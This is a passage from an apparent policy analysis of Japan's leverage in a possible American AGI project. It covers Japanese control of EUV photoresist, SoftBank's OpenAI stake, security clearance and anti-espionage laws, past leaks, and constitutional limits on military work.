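| Photoresist for EUV | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical | 90 to 95 percent | Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) |
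| Blank masks for EUV | Hoya | Dominant | SNS Tech (South Korea) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO | About half | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
| Machines that coat and develop EUV photoresist | Tokyo Electron | Close to 100 percent | A dry method from Lam Research (United States) |
| Machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec | Close to 100 percent | Other inspection methods from KLA (United States) |

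Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, puts the Japanese share of EUV photoresist at about 90 percent, while TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 95 percent. The figure for Tokyo Electron comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and is several years old.

Wafers are probably the weakest bargaining asset in the table. Chipmakers could not quickly replace half of the world's supply, but three large foreign companies already make good wafers, and GlobalWafers opened a factory in Texas in 2025. Lasertec has few rivals in making machines that check masks for defects. Each mask carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, so a speck on it can spoil the same spot on every chip. But the machines last, and a factory that already owned one could keep checking its masks for some time after deliveries stopped. Photoresist would run out sooner because factories use it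 up every day.

### If the photoresist stopped

A Tokyo Electron machine spreads a thin layer of photoresist on a wafer. EUV light, patterned by the mask, changes the resist where it hits, and a liquid then washes some of the resist away. The remaining resist protects the areas beneath it while other machines etch the bare areas. The factory repeats this for many layers. Digital Today reports that a 2-nanometre chip has over 30 percent more EUV layers than a 3-nanometre one.

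If Japanese exports stopped, TSMC could keep making AI chips until it used up its stock of photoresist. It cannot keep a very large stock because the material spoils within months. Suppose, for illustration, that TSMC had enough for two months and that a chip took another two months to leave the factory after its last EUV layer. Deliveries to Nvidia would stay steady for about four months and then drop sharply. The South Korean companies that make memory for AI processors would have similar trouble.

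However, chips already in data centres would keep working, so an American project a year from AGI might finish with the computers it had. A project that needed five more years of growth in compute would be in serious difficulty.

South Korea's experience gives some idea of how soon substitutes could appear. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Tokyo soon approved some shipments and Samsung's factories kept running, but the South Korean government and chipmakers began paying for local alternatives. Digital Today reports that these have replaced many ordinary Japanese materials, while the most advanced processes still depend on Japan. Seven years under normal commercial conditions was therefore not enough to end that dependence.

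An emergency programme would go faster, partly because price would hardly matter. Digital Today gives an average price of $1,800 a gallon for EUV photoresist. If each coat used 3 millilitres and a chip had 20 EUV layers, the resist for a whole wafer would cost less than $30, while an advanced wafer sells for around $20,000. Paying ten times as much for a substitute would therefore add little to a chipmaker's costs. Months of testing would cost it far more, since a new resist behaves differently under light and can ruin chips at first. A usable substitute within a year or two seems possible, but this is a guess.

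American companies would have a head start in replacing Japanese photoresist. Lam Research has developed a way to deposit resist from a gas, which could replace both Japanese liquid resist and Tokyo Electron's machines. JSR owns Inpria, an American developer of EUV photoresist, and, according to TrendForce, was due to open a plant in South Korea by the end of 2026. A Japanese export ban would have little effect on production in the United States or South Korea.

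If Japan withheld exports from chipmakers, it would lose its best customers, who would never again rely on it so heavily. The cutoff would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt any American laboratory, since most of the advanced chip factories are there. Washington could then retaliate against Rapidus or hold back the Nvidia chips that Japanese AI runs on.

### SoftBank's money

Japan's other large asset is capital, and most of what it has put into frontier AI came from one company. SoftBank finished a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in October 2026, in three equal payments, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). This brought its total to $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent of the company. It is more than ten times the most that the Japanese government may spend on Noetra's national model. SoftBank valued the stake at $99.6 billion, as Singh (2026) reports in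 *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*

SoftBank is also building data centres for OpenAI. In January 2025 the two companies and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States, with SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. A year later SoftBank and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Texas. Noetra's planned data centre in Japan is less than an eighth that size.

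These holdings give the Japanese government very little leverage. It doesn't own SoftBank and ordinarily can't tell the company how to vote its shares. SoftBank doesn't control OpenAI either, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors. The data centres are in the United States, where the law lets the government restrict foreign investors on national security grounds, so in a dispute Washington would have more power over SoftBank's assets than Tokyo would.

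SoftBank's debts might even weaken Japan's position, because a company that needs OpenAI to do well has a strong reason to lobby Tokyo to accept whatever terms Washington offers. In September 2026 SoftBank took an $11.9 billion loan from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It had also reopened talks on borrowing $10 billion against its OpenAI shares after an earlier attempt stalled, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. On 20 November SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58 percent during a wider sell-off, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

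Future SoftBank investment would give Japan more bargaining power than the money SoftBank has already spent, but under Forethought's design it would earn SoftBank profits and no vote. The Japanese government has more control over JSR than over SoftBank, because a government-backed fund bought JSR in 2024.

### An ally that cannot threaten

A threat to withhold photoresist would work only if American officials believed it. If Washington refused to give way, Japan would have to back down or begin an economic war with the country that protects it from China. An embargo would also slow the supply of chips to the forces that would defend Japan. American officials could expect Japan to back down, so they would have little reason to make concessions.

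In 1989 Shintaro Ishihara, a nationalist member of the Diet, argued in a best-selling book that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. No Japanese government tried this. That same year, Japan accepted nearly all of the new American conditions on the FS-X fighter, even though Japan had about half of the world's chip market.

Supporters of strategic indispensability can answer that Japan doesn't need to threaten anyone, because Washington would lose something by leaving it out anyway. It is not obvious how much. If Washington built AGI without Japan, Tokyo Ohka and Shin-Etsu would presumably go on selling photoresist, and the project would still get its chips. But the project might also want Japanese engineers to develop a resist for a secret new chip, or want priority when supplies ran short. The Japanese government would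 have more reason to arrange this if it had a stake in the project than if Washington had shut it out.

Japan's help against China may be worth even more. China depends almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for the photoresist used to make 7- to 65-nanometre chips, according to a newspaper report cited by TrendForce. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, wants its members to cooperate on "aligning our export controls" and to secure choke points in the supply chain, according to Asia Times. Japanese companies lose sales when they turn away Chinese customers, and Beijing can retaliate, so Tokyo could reasonably ask for something in return.

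Japan has already offered much of this help, so it has less to bargain with. In the Pax Silica Declaration, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan endorsed cooperation on enforcing policies that protect sensitive technology. It would probably also keep advanced materials from the Chinese military even without a reward.

Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) supports the argument that being indispensable gives a country bargaining power. It finds that Washington seems to have chosen Pax Silica's members for what they can contribute, which in Japan's case is semiconductor manufacturing expertise. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has declined to sign, but the United States has kept courting it. A country with irreplaceable technology can apparently refuse an American invitation and still receive another.

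Being needed seems to help a country less once it has joined a project. Japan supplied nearly all of the world's EUV photoresist in June 2026, but Washington gave Japan no exemption when it restricted Anthropic's models. Japan's assets could probably get it into an AGI project, but they would be more useful for improving the terms before it joined than for enforcing them afterwards.

### Vetted staff and protected secrets

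The people running an American AGI project would want assurance that a Japanese engineer would not copy the model weights for a foreign government. Japanese officials have worried for years that allies doubt Japan's ability to keep such secrets. The Japan Times (2023) reported fears in March 2023 that Japan would be kept out of important research projects and closer ties with the Five Eyes because it lacked a comprehensive clearance system. Two months later, Takaichi, then economic security minister, told The Japan Times (2023) that without a new law Japanese companies risked missing out on sensitive chip and cyber security contracts with allies.

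| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy law of 2013 | In force since December 2014 | Up to ten years in prison for leaking designated state secrets |
| Clearance law of 2024 | In force since May 2025 | Vetting for access to economic security secrets, and up to five years in prison for leaks |
| Active cyber defence law of 2025 | Taking effect in stages until 2027 | Lets the police and armed forces disable attackers' servers |
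| Intelligence council law of 2026 | Bureau open since July | Puts intelligence work under the prime minister's leadership |
| Anti-espionage law | Bill expected in spring 2027 at the earliest | A register of foreign agents, with penalties |

The 2013 secrecy law covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Jiji Press' *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets* describes a December 2025 draft revision that would extend it to economic security. The government would also keep checking people after clearing them, so it could respond if their circumstances changed.

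The 2024 *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (English text from Japanese Law Translation) brought company employees into a similar system. To clear a SoftBank engineer to maintain computers in Japan that held a copy of the project's model, a ministry would have to designate the relevant information as secret and approve SoftBank as a contractor. If the engineer agreed to vetting, the Cabinet Office would examine matters such as jobs, criminal record, foreign travel and drinking habits, according to Kyodo/APP's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*.

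No company employee had gone through this process by the end of 2025. Government agencies had asked for checks on 217 of their own people, and 18 had been told they passed, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026). These figures cover less than eight months of a new system. Japan has cleared more than 100,000 people under its older secrecy law, most of them in the armed forces and the defence ministry, so it can vet on a large scale, but it had yet to do so for the private engineers who would run an AI data centre. Foreign governments seem willing to use the new system, since the first secrets under the law included information on quantum technology that they had given to Japan's foreign ministry.

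Both laws protect only information that the Japanese government has designated. If OpenAI gave its weights directly to a Japanese company, the law on trade secrets would probably apply instead. Washington might therefore prefer a Japanese ministry to hold any copy, which would also suit the Japanese government if it wanted control over the copy.

RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* (2026), a commentary from a London defence think tank, points to another gap in the secrecy law, which does not make it a crime to work secretly for a foreign power or take money from its intelligence service. The planned anti-espionage law is supposed to help. In November the National Police Agency proposed that people should have to register if they met three conditions, according to 日本時事新聞: they acted on a foreign government's instructions, they meant to influence Japanese elections or policy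 for its benefit, and they contacted officials, spread information or offered money or other benefits. This would do little to stop a spy who copied an AI model but did not try to influence elections or policy.

The agency also wants to punish agents who deceive or threaten people, whether or not they have registered. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that the government may submit the bill as early as spring 2027.

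Japan has moved faster on organisation. The National Intelligence Bureau opened on 31 July with about 730 staff, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Launches National Intelligence Bureau*. It replaced an older office and serves a council of ministers that Takaichi chairs. The governing coalition also wants a foreign intelligence agency by the end of fiscal 2027, as Adnkronos' *Japan Prime Minister's Office to Lead Intelligence Efforts* reports. The law creating the bureau passed with opposition votes, which the LDP needed in the upper house. Lowy Institute's *How 40 years of failed intelligence reform finally succeeded* attributes the reform's success to a modest design that the public would accept. An anti-spying law will be harder to pass because it affects citizens more directly.

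RUSI expects these reforms to make Japan less dependent on American intelligence and give it more to trade with other governments. The laws Washington would demand could therefore also strengthen Japan's bargaining position.

### Secure data centres and past leaks

If Japan hosted some of the project's computers, it would also have to keep hackers out. Its active cyber defence law lets the authorities act before an attack does damage, for example by deleting a harmful program from the attacker's server. The cabinet set these operations to start on 1 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). To find attackers, officials will analyse data such as IP addresses and traffic patterns without reading the messages (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*).

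A secure facility needs more than this. According to 日本時事新聞, the National Intelligence Bureau still listed a cloud system for highly sensitive information as something to introduce in November. Until Japan has such facilities, Washington might insist on American guards and administrators at any Japanese site. Such a data centre would be a little like an American base, and Tokyo would have much less control over it than it has over Kibo.

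American doubts about Japan's ability to protect secrets stem from past leaks. In 2000 a Japanese naval officer passed documents to a Russian military attaché. In 2006 and 2007 investigators learned that a junior officer had copied details of the American Aegis air-defence system onto a disc and given it to colleagues, who made more copies. Hughes and Ogi recount in *Japan's Information Security and Defence Reforms* (2026) that the United States temporarily stopped shipping parts for a Japanese destroyer's Aegis radar. Tokyo was pressing at the time to buy the F-22 stealth fighter, but Washington never sold Japan the aircraft.

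More recent complaints have been about hacking. In April 2022 Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, reportedly told LDP politicians that cyber security was the "biggest weak point" of the alliance. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers had got into Japan's defence networks. Suspected Chinese hackers also breached the government's cyber security centre that year.

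Companies and research institutes have had leaks too. In 2025 a Tokyo court convicted a Chinese researcher at AIST, the state institute that owns ABCI 3.0, of sending research data to a Chinese company. In a 2026 case, a Russian official using a false name and nationality approached a company employee in the street and asked for documents, according to 日本時事新聞.

Hughes and Ogi think that critics have exaggerated Japan's failings and that its secrecy practice was often better than outsiders assumed. The armed forces have had secrecy rules since 1954, including special ones for American weapons. However, these rules covered only an "inner circle" of officers and traditional defence contractors. Hughes and Ogi's argument is a fair defence of Japan's record on fighters and missiles, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the people who build Japanese models mostly work outside that circle.

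The United States has had major leaks of its own, including Edward Snowden's in 2013. But it would own most of the technology in an AGI project, so it could demand that Japan meet security standards it has not always met itself.

### Domestic limits on military work

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and forbids Japan from maintaining "war potential". Japanese governments have long read it as allowing forces for self-defence, and since 2014 as also allowing Japan to help a close partner under attack if the attack threatens Japan's survival. The article does not prevent Japan from developing AI for its defence. But the cabinet would face a serious legal dispute if Washington wanted to use a Japanese data centre to plan a war that did not threaten Japan.

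The constitution also protects the secrecy of communications, which is one reason the cyber law limits what officials may analyse and puts them under an independent committee. An American demand for wider surveillance around a data centre could conflict with the same protection.

Japan's export rules would hinder cooperation with the United States less than with most countries. Japan has allowed transfers of military technology to its ally since 1983, long before it loosened its general limits on arms exports. But in principle, a government that receives Japanese military technology needs Tokyo's consent to pass it to a third country. If Japanese engineers contributed part of a military AI system, Washington might have to ask Tokyo before sharing the system with Britain or Australia. American officials would probably want Japan to give that consent in advance.

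Universities may be more reluctant than the government. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scholars, pledged in 1950 and 1967 not to do research for war. In 2017 it reaffirmed both pledges and criticised a defence ministry fund for civilian researchers. Some universities then discouraged their staff from applying, though interest in the fund has since recovered. Many academics would also dislike background checks and limits on publishing. An AGI project could do most of its work in companies and state institutes, but it would lose some good researchers and their students.

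### Shares, rankings and time

Measures of a country's capability can mislead both sides in a negotiation. CSIS notes that two comparisons of national cyber power rank Japan low, largely because it has little ability to carry out cyberattacks. Protecting a data centre takes different skills, so the rankings are a poor guide to whether Japan could keep model weights safe. The number of people with security clearances is not a much better guide, because a single cleared person can leak a secret.

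Market shares have a similar flaw. They measure sales in normal times, while bargaining power depends on how long a buyer could manage without the seller. A supplier with 90 percent of a market would have far less power if customers could replace it in three months than if replacing it took three years. In the case of AGI, the supplier's power also depends on how close the project is to finishing. A two-year gap in supplies would matter enormously to a project with five years of work ahead, but hardly at all to one that already had the chips it needed.

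The most useful information is confidential. TSMC knows how many weeks of photoresist it keeps in stock, and Lam Research knows how close its substitute is to being ready. American officials could ask both companies before making Japan an offer.
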